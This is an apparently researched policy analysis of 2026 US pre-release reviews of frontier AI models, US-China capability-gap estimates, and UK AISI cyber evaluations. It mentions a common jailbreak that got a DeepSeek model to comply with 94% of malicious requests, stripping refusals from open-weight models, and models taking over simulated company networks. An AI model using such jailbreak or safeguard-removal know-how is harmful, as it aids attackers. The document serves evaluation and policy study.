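The first prominent case, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, came before the framework existed. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the model's release since before the order against Anthropic (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). On June 25 Axios reported that two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the one led by the National Cyber Director, had asked the company to release the model only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

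OpenAI confirmed the request the next day in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and was starting with a limited preview "at their request". The three models were Sol, the strongest; Terra, for everyday work; and Luna, the cheapest. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) put the number of preview partners at about 20. OpenAI gave their names to the government but did not publish them. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

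The reported reasons for the delay come from unnamed sources or second-hand accounts. Axios' source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. Lutnick, who spoke to Altman on June 24, wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model. Kundu (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, relays another reason, which was to give American intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the model.

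Calling Sol "Mythos-like" compares it with another model but doesn't establish that it adds to what adversaries can already do. OpenAI's results give the comparison some support. The company reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much output. However, Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected companies, so most adversaries did not have it. The relevant comparison was with models they could use, such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7. If Sol was much better than those, its resemblance to Mythos was a good reason for caution. No official has published a comparison of Sol with those models.

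OpenAI also said that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, and more effort to draw out Sol's abilities might have changed it. The company warned that tests cannot cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

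The case for delaying Terra was weaker. OpenAI said it performed competitively with GPT-5.5, which was already on public sale, at half the price. If Terra was also no better at cyberattacks, its only advantage to attackers was the lower price, which could let an attacker limited by money make twice as many attempts. But OpenAI also reported that Terra and Luna improved strongly on a second exploitation test when they had more time to reason. Still, a finding on Sol would not have settled whether to delay the other two. It is unclear whether officials asked OpenAI to hold back all three or OpenAI simply launched them together.

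The preview lasted 13 days. CAISI ran additional tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, which relays Axios. Commerce then approved a wide release, and OpenAI opened all three models to the public on July 9. The report of the approval relied on one unnamed person, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*. None of these accounts includes the test results or describes any change to the models that satisfied officials.

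The baseline also rose during those 13 days. Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on July 1, so anyone able to get past its safeguards could already use a Mythos-class model when GPT-5.6 came out. That would have been a reasonable incremental-risk argument for ending the delay, but there is no public sign that officials used it.

### Whether the reviews are mandatory

Parts of the trade press treated the review as voluntary in name only. Engadget introduced Washenko (2026), *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*, with the words "So much for voluntary review." Kundu called the government's request a directive, and Engadget's July article said OpenAI "had to submit" the models for approval.

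No published document shows that OpenAI was legally required to delay. Section 3(b) of the order calls the framework voluntary, and section 3(c) says that section 3 must not be read as authorising any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. OpenAI described a request and said it agreed because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

Still, section 3(c) only limits what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves the powers agencies have under other laws, including Commerce's power to send an is-informed letter. Commerce had sent Anthropic one on June 12. According to Sacks, it did so after a request failed. OpenAI received its own request within two weeks of that letter. Nobody has reported that officials threatened OpenAI with a similar letter, but its executives almost certainly knew that Commerce could send one.

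The delay also went beyond what the order describes. The order's 30 days end when a developer releases a model to trusted partners, and OpenAI's partners already had GPT-5.6 while the public was waiting. According to Mint's *OpenAI set for broad GPT-5.6 rollout after US govt nod*, officials were deciding such releases case by case. They had no published rule, voluntary or binding, for the stage between partner release and public release.

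### The August framework

The administration finished the framework on time. On August 3 an official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House discussed the framework with selected technology companies but left out most smaller and open-source developers. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. It was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or say whether one had taken place.

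Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and then sued. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) presents the group's side of the case. The first release was 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The group then narrowed its request to the framework, the terms for companies joining the clearinghouse, the identity of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the scheme.

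On October 30 the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the reply, which lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The government withheld that document under three exemptions, which protect classified information, information that another statute keeps secret, and privileged internal papers. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, officials refused to release the records despite a September agreement with the group. The White House appears not to have published the framework by early December.

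Outsiders know little about the framework's contents, and only from leaks. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on three sources, that the framework covers closed models and exempts open-source ones. During the 30 days, the model stays in a secure environment, and the developer's employees can make only limited use of it. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, citing Politico, adds that the reviews cover only American developers' top products and leave out cheaper software.

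If the leaks are accurate, the reviews gather evidence about the new American model but not about the foreign models an adversary might use instead. Officials would need another source to establish what an adversary can already do. The exemption for open models is also awkward, because each good open model permanently improves what every adversary has. The exemption is easier to defend if open models are far enough behind closed ones that they rarely add anything new, but someone would have to keep checking that gap.

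### GPT-6 Astra and the Super Intelligence Force

In early September Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its new model, GPT-6 Astra, for review, and called the process "productive". CBS News reported the remark but gave no findings from the review. The public learned of the review because Altman chose to mention it. Outsiders still depend on what companies or officials choose to disclose about later models, so they can't work out how many models the government has reviewed or how often it has asked for a delay.

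On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. It is to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report would be due at the start of February 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement. The White House said in November that Trump had formally established the force, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well.

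None of these descriptions includes a role for the Force in deciding whether a model is covered or when a developer may release it. Its best-documented activity concerns the White House accord of September 29, in which six companies promised internal controls and outside audits. On December 3, members of the administration's AI task force, apparently the same body, met the companies to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31. The controls and audits check how a company runs its models, but don't require anyone to find out what an adversary could do without the models.

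The statement after the meeting contained one public judgement of risk. It repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That may be right, but the summary of the statement gives no evidence for it, and a threat can be serious without being immediate or widespread.

### Checking a secret standard

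Some of the secrecy is justified. Publishing cyber tests would show adversaries which abilities the NSA considers dangerous, and might reveal weaknesses that defenders haven't fixed yet. Developers could also train a model to do well or badly on them. Semafor's columnist argues that the reviews mainly give the government early knowledge of what is coming, which is useful for attack as well as defence. A government would want to keep that knowledge private anyway, he says. He also doubts that there is much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe.

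An incremental-risk determination would need even more secrecy than the threshold in the June order. To describe the baseline properly, officials would have to say what a foreign service can already do, and perhaps how they know. Publishing those details could expose an intelligence source and reveal which of the service's tools U.S. officials have discovered.

But this reasoning applies far better to the tests and the intelligence than to the framework. The order classifies only the benchmarking process. A White House spokesperson, quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, said the administration would not broadcast material to everyone just because it was unclassified, which implies that it could publish at least some of what it is withholding without breaching classification rules. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s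 Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that details useful to attackers should stay secret, but objects to hiding the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging one, because outsiders then can't tell whether the evaluators are competent or whether a company got its approval through political favour.

Secrecy also makes honest mistakes harder to find. Outsiders could check for weak elicitation, an incomplete baseline or too few trials without seeing the test questions. They would need to know which models were compared, how many attempts each had, how long the testers spent on each, and whether the testers had removed the safeguards. A foreign intelligence service would learn very little from a list of commercially available comparison models, but a researcher could have used it to notice, for example, that nobody had tested the newest Chinese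 release.

Officials will learn more from wrongly clearing a model than from wrongly delaying one. If criminals use a cleared model in a major attack, the mistake may become public. But delaying a model that would have added nothing to what adversaries can already do hurts customers and defenders who never learn what the tests found, and officials have no failure to explain.

Liu proposes an independent check that would keep the tests secret. The NSA currently sets the standard and applies it, and no one outside the agency is there to catch its errors. Under her proposal, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. The centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make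 the final decision. Liu also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

The proposal would add time to a review that lasts at most 30 days, though Liu considers the delay manageable. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would pay the centres, so they would be less independent of the government than of the developers. They could still catch a badly run test, but they might not notice a missing baseline if their instructions were only to check whether a model crosses the NSA's threshold, because they would have no reason to ask what else an adversary could use.

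## How the US government measures the gap with Chinese models

An official who wants to know what an adversary can do without a new American model would naturally start with the best Chinese models, most of which are open-weight. The closest thing to a published US baseline is a series of evaluations by CAISI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to study leading Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI has since published five reports, the last jointly with UK AISI.

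| Chinese model | Days from release to report | Capability tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 and two versions of R1 | about 40 for V3.1 | 13 | behind US models, no figure in months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 36 | 8 | behind US models, no figure in months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 9 | about eight months behind |
| GLM-5.2 | 31 | 9 | similar to a US model six months older |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 2, both cyber | well behind the best US models, no figure in months |

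CAISI published its two July reports, on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, after the administration had reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments. It appears to have published nothing on a Chinese model since, although GLM-5.3 came out in August, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

### The five evaluations

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). Thirteen measured performance, and the rest covered matters such as security and censorship. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. The original R1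 was more than eight months old by the time of the report, so its scores were already out of date.

CAISI also found that a revised version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick cited the report's findings as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, which is a fair warning to a company choosing a model for its customers. For an incremental-risk determination, however, the same result raises the baseline of what an adversary can already do, because a model that seldom refuses is more useful to an attacker.

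Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025, and CAISI reported on it on December 12. K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but trailed GPT-5 and Opus 4 on cyber and software tasks. On CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, it scored 50.5%, against 65.6% for GPT-5 and 36.7% for DeepSeek V3.1. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, it scored 40%, the same as V3.1, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Someone who looked only at CVE-Bench would have concluded that Chinese models were catching up quickly in cyber, but the Cybench scores showed no progress.

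DeepSeek released V4 Pro on April 24, 2026. A week later CAISI (2026) published its first estimate of a lag measured in months. It compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI put V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was eight months old, while DeepSeek's own results put it about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old.

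CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had configured the model correctly. For multi-step tasks, it gave every model the same simple agent program (software that lets a model use tools and see the results) and the same limit on how much text the model could read and write. But on the only cyber test, CAISI ran V4 Pro on just a subset of the hacking puzzles and used a statistical model to estimate its results on the rest.

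CAISI covered GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, more fully. Z.ai released the model on June 16, and CAISI (2026) finished testing it on July 8 and published the result on July 17. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the scores and the set-up in detail. The following table combines some of these scores with scores from the V4 Pro report.

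| Test (score in %) | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (writing exploits for flaws in Chrome's V8 engine) | 57 | 41 | – | 21 | – |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 66 | 71 | 46 | 39 | 32, estimated |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 80 | 78 | 60 | 42 | 44 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 90 | 81 | 79 | 75 | 74 |
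| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | – | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 93 | 96 | 91 | 91 | 90 |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics competition) | 95 | 99 | 94 | 98 | 96 |

For the capability tests in July, CAISI switched off the outer filters on Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 so that refusals would not lower their scores. It did not remove the refusals that developers had trained into the models. An adversary can remove these from an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, but they probably made little difference to its ExploitBench score, since it never refused in the ten exploit tasks that CAISI checked for refusals.

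The ExploitBench scores are the closest the government has come to publishing the comparison missing from the dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They support the administration's view that Mythos-class models were well ahead of anything from China at writing exploits. But the scores are for the April model, not the two models in Lutnick's order, and CAISI published them after Commerce had withdrawn the order. GPT-5.5, which was already on sale to the public, did at least as well as Mythos Preview on the hacking puzzles.

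Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, early enough to warn defenders before the weights were due. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It never reached arbitrary code execution, the point at which an attacker can run any program on the target, while the strongest models reached it on 20 of 41 flaws on average. In a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. UK AISI and CAISI did not estimate an overall lag, and they described their cyber estimate as more uncertain than for other models because it rested on ExploitBench alone.

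A week therefore seems enough for a partial answer and about three weeks for a broad one. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release, according to a translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). CAISI would probably have to prepare most of the comparison beforehand to meet that deadline.

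### From test scores to months

A score of 44% on one test and 90% on another doesn't translate directly into time. CAISI gets from scores to months in six steps:

1. It collects the results of 35 models on the tasks of about 16 benchmarks.
2. It assumes that each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and that the chance of the model solving the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. Designers of school examinations use the same approach, called item response theory.
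3. It finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, giving each field equal weight and, within a field, each benchmark equal weight.
4. It puts the abilities on a scale like that of chess ratings, on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.)
5. It plots each model's rating against its release date. For each country it picks out the frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model from that country, and draws the straight line that fits them best.
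6. It reads off how many months the Chinese line runs behind the American one at the same height.

V4 Pro's rating was 800 and GPT-5.5's was 1,260. A difference of 460 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. The gap can also be expressed in months. GPT-5, the American model with about the same rating as V4 Pro, was released on August 7, 2025, about eight and a half months before V4 Pro.

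CAISI gave V4 Pro's rating a 95% margin of plus or minus 28 points. If GPT-5 rated about 800, the American frontier rose 460 points in eight and a half months, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, 28 points correspond to roughly two weeks. CAISI did not state a margin for the eight-month gap. In July it drew 95% confidence bands around its trend lines, which show the other straight lines that would also fit.

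These margins don't account for the choice of tests, which can matter more. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro have nearly the same scores on most of the tests they share, yet CAISI matched V4 Pro to a model from August 2025 and GLM-5.2 to one from December 2025. This may be partly because CAISI dropped the abstract puzzles, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and added ExploitBench. The change of tests may therefore explain part of the apparent narrowing of the gap from eight months to six.

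The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability in every field. V4 Pro matched the best American models at competition mathematics but was far behind them at hacking puzzles. Its rating of 800 falls between its levels in these two fields, so it doesn't describe either well.

Other units can make the same gap look smaller. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. China Daily is state-run, but a test run honestly can easily produce a figure that small. On the science questions, V4 Pro was one point behind Opus 4.6 because both scored near the maximum, which left little room for a difference.

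### Why another careful estimate was four months

Four weeks after CAISI's report on V4 Pro, the research organisation Epoch AI published an estimate of the gap that was half as large. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, they took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better than it. The two dates were four months apart on average.

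They were comparing open with closed models rather than Chinese with American ones, but this probably explains little of the difference, since most of the best open models were Chinese. The two groups also seem to have roughly agreed on how good those models were. CAISI put V4 Pro level with GPT-5. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model released on April 20, scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's table, just above GPT-5 at 150.0 and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5.

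Much of the disagreement can come from how one counts the months. CAISI's comparison counted from GPT-5's release in August 2025, which put Kimi K2.6 more than eight months behind. Epoch AI counts from the last day before a better closed model appeared. By that rule, if GPT-5 led until Gemini 3 Pro came out on November 18, Kimi K2.6 was only five months behind. Both answers are reasonable. The first is the age of the model that Kimi K2.6 matched, and the second is how long ago the best American model was still no better than Kimi K2.6. But CAISI's trend lines also gave eight months, so the starting date can't fully explain the disagreement.

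Epoch AI's method also favored the open models. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When they instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six. Under the 5% rule, noisier data make the lag look shorter, because a weaker model comes out ahead more often by chance.

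The choice between public and private tests can have a larger effect. *How far behind are open models* (2026), an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong by the team behind the coding test WeirdML, compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it measured how many months after a closed model first reached a given score an open model did the same. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests, whose questions are not published, but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

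This is probably because developers train their models on tasks like those in the published tests, and sometimes on the test questions themselves. Epoch AI later warned that its estimate may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests. V4 Pro's scores partly fit this pattern. The model was 16 points behind Opus 4.6 on the private PortBench test and one point behind on the public science questions. But it was also 14 points behind on the public hacking puzzles, so the kind of task matters too. The tests on which Chinese models did worst mostly required long sequences of actions or unfamiliar reasoning.

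Private tests can also exaggerate the gap. The WeirdML team points out that the developers of some closed models may have seen part of the private material. It also notes that testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower the scores unnoticed. Hosting faults explain less of the gap CAISI measured, because CAISI ran the models itself and checked them against the developers' results.

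Elicitation can also change the scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without an instruction that Z.ai recommends. The model scored 21% on ExploitBench in one July report and 24% in the other. CAISI gives every model the same agent program to make the comparison fair, but a hacking unit would build its software around its chosen model and might get better performance from it.

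The two groups also tested different models. Epoch AI's index includes only models with enough public test results, and V4 Pro had no score in its table. The difference in models cannot explain every discrepancy, because analysts also disagree about the same model. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a developer who publishes as yaroslavvb (2026) calculated lags from the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models. By that measure, GLM-5.2 matched an American model only 3.4 months older, while CAISI's figure was six months.

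In the invented example of the hacking group, the control would prevent 8.4 intrusions if the lead lasted four months and 16.8 if it lasted eight.

### Criticism of the tests and their presentation

The report on V4 Pro drew the most criticism. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda, and pointed out that CAISI's chart showed the gap widening while Artificial Analysis found it roughly constant. An article from the news site Decrypt, reposted in Russian by takoekino.pro as *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026), objected that two of the nine benchmarks were closed, so outsiders could not reproduce the result, and that the gap was largest on those two.

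The first half of Decrypt's objection is right, because outsiders cannot rerun PortBench and must rely on the foundation that owns ARC-AGI-2 for its closed part. The second half wrongly cites the hacking puzzles as an example of a closed test. CAISI describes them as public, and V4 Pro was furthest behind GPT-5.5 on them.

A reader of the LessWrong post noticed that CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores are lower than the official ones. Opus 4.6 scored 63% instead of about 69%, and GPT-5.5 scored 79% instead of 85%. CAISI says in its report that it averages the scores differently. Both American models lost about six points, so the change is unlikely to have favoured them over V4 Pro.

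CAISI doesn't seem to have replied to its critics by name. But in its report it says it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, which is an answer to the charge that it picked tests to embarrass DeepSeek. It has also published findings that favour Chinese developers. In May 2026 it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven tests, whereas in September 2025 it had reported that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Decrypt also criticised how CAISI chose the American model in the May comparison, but that choice affected only the comparison of costs, not the estimate of an eight-month gap.

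The presentation of the first report is harder to defend. In the press release, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and the report called Chinese models "adversary AI", as noted in South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). CAISI's later reports use drier language. Lutnick's department still has two reasons to welcome a large gap, since it makes American products look better and strengthens the case for controlling their export. These incentives are a good reason to want tests that outsiders can repeat, though they are not evidence that anyone altered the results.

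### What a general lag leaves out

CAISI and Epoch AI both measure the lag by comparing today's Chinese models with past American ones. An official deciding on a control needs to know when Chinese models will match today's American models, which could take more or less time than the past lag suggests. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, warned in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as the United States restricts chips and cracks down on distillation. Rankings also change quickly. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September, The Korea Times reported.

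The amount of progress in a month also varies. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that the model was about six months behind the closed frontier, and remarked that this was fewer months than before but "the months are denser now". When the frontier is moving faster, a shorter lag can mean a larger gap in capability.

A general lag is also weak evidence about a particular weapon or attack. In the V4 Pro report, cyber counted for a fifth of the overall rating, as much as mathematics. When CAISI rated cyber separately in July, GLM-5.2 matched the four-month-old Opus 4.6, which put it four months behind instead of six. UK AISI estimated a cyber lag of four to seven months for the same model, and in October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated six to seven months for GLM-5.3.

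None of CAISI's published capability tests covers military work such as choosing targets or analysing intelligence. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has offered an assessment rather than a measurement. According to Huxiu, it thinks the leading Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, although their energy use and slow responses have limited deployment.

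For some tasks an older model is good enough, so the lag hardly matters. According to the think tank's report, DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, scored 38.6% on a test of virology skills on which people averaged 22.6%. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who needs only that kind of attack gains little from a better American model, except perhaps a lower price or fewer failures.

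How much a higher success rate helps an attacker depends on the target. Kimi K3 took over the whole simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can try ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A higher success rate matters far more against a network whose defenders notice the first failure. The simulated network had no active defenders. With only ten attempts, Kimi K3's true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

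These comparisons leave out unreleased models, except for the few that developers share with testers. Epoch AI warns that leading American companies do not always release their best models, so the true gap may be larger than it appears. But a Chinese company or military laboratory could also have an unreleased model that CAISI's tests of public models would not reveal. Such a model would raise the baseline for the adversary that most worries Washington.

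An adversary can also combine models. Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model, on ten practice break-ins. V4 Pro was weaker alone, but it approached the targets differently, so the pair could do more than GLM-5.1 by itself. CAISI tested each Chinese model separately with a plain agent program, so its scores are better read as a minimum for what a state hacking unit could do.

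## What Britain's AI Security Institute can measure

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. In about two years it tested more than 30 frontier systems, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute is much better funded than CAISI, and its tests are closer to real tasks because it has built simulated company networks and counts how often a model takes one over.

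### Tasks timed against human experts

The institute's basic cyber test is a set of short tasks (96 by July 2026) that each test a particular skill, such as finding a weakness in a website. The easiest suit someone with a technical job who knows little about security, and the hardest require at least ten years' experience. The institute timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates of how long the rest would take.

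The institute calculates a model's time horizon from its success rates. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long an expert takes, that the model completes with a given reliability. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a post from May 2026, uses a reliability of 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, which means it would succeed four times out of five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the ones in the set.

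In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model gave a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The institute could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

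The test was also nearly too easy for the two models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well once UK AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) on how much text a model may read and write. The scores were too close to the maximum to show which model was better. UK AISI keeps the token limit low so that it can compare new models with old ones, but results under a low limit understate what a patient attacker could get from a model.

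### The simulated network attack

To test longer attacks, the institute built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines that takes 32 steps to take over. It estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do so. The institute and CAISI later tested Kimi K3 on this network. The model starts with access to the network, is told to attack, and can use up to 100 million tokens. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeovers in April 2026. The table adds results from May and July.

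| Published | Model | Complete takeovers | Average step reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 0 of 10 | 11 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

The newer version of Mythos Preview also took over Cooling Tower, a second network that includes industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done that before. The April version had got stuck in the network's ordinary IT systems. Developers can keep training a model under the same name, so a finding about one version may not hold for the next.

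Both networks are easier targets than a well-run company's network. Nobody defends them, and the tests don't penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers of The Last Ones also built in a route to the goal. UK AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

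### What ten attempts can settle

UK AISI published its results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 the month before the June dispute. The results give only weak support to the administration's claim that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. The newer Mythos Preview took over the network twice as often as GPT-5.5, but each model had only ten attempts, so the difference could be luck.

Fisher's exact test is a standard way to check whether chance could explain the difference. It assumes that the two models are equally good, so that the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts. There are 167,960 ways to choose nine attempts out of 20, and in 62,120 of them one model or the other gets at least six of the nine successes. A split at least as uneven as the real one would therefore occur by chance 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37). Researchers usually want less than 5% before they call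 a difference established. With GPT-5.5 at 3 of 10, Mythos Preview would have needed 9 of 10 to meet that threshold.

The models may still differ, because the results are compatible with anything from GPT-5.5 succeeding about 12 percentage points more often to Mythos Preview succeeding about 60 points more often. With the other figures in the invented example unchanged, an export control would prevent 42 intrusions at the top of that range and none at the bottom.

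If the success rates stayed at exactly 60% and 30%, 20 attempts with each model would bring p down to 0.11, and 30 would bring it down to 0.04. In practice, the rates would vary a little by chance in each new series. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, the institute would need between 42 and 49 attempts with each model, depending on the statistical test. With 10 attempts each, that chance would be about 12%.

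The extra attempts would be affordable. A full-length attempt with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so 90 attempts would cost less than $8,000. But fifty attempts on The Last Ones would not show how well a model does on a network built differently, so an official would probably learn more from five attempts on each of ten networks.

The Cooling Tower takeovers are better evidence that Mythos Preview could do something GPT-5.5 could not. But even if GPT-5.5 had ten attempts there and failed them all, the difference would not be statistically significant (p = 0.21). In CAISI's July scores, Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits and slightly behind at hacking puzzles.

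On a network where failed attempts go unnoticed, the difference between the models would hardly matter, because an attacker who tries five times has at least an 83% chance of success with either one.

The comparison is only indirectly relevant to the June order, because UK AISI had tested two versions of Mythos Preview, while the order covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes Mythos 5 as a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks, so the Mythos Preview results probably slightly underestimate what Mythos 5 can do.

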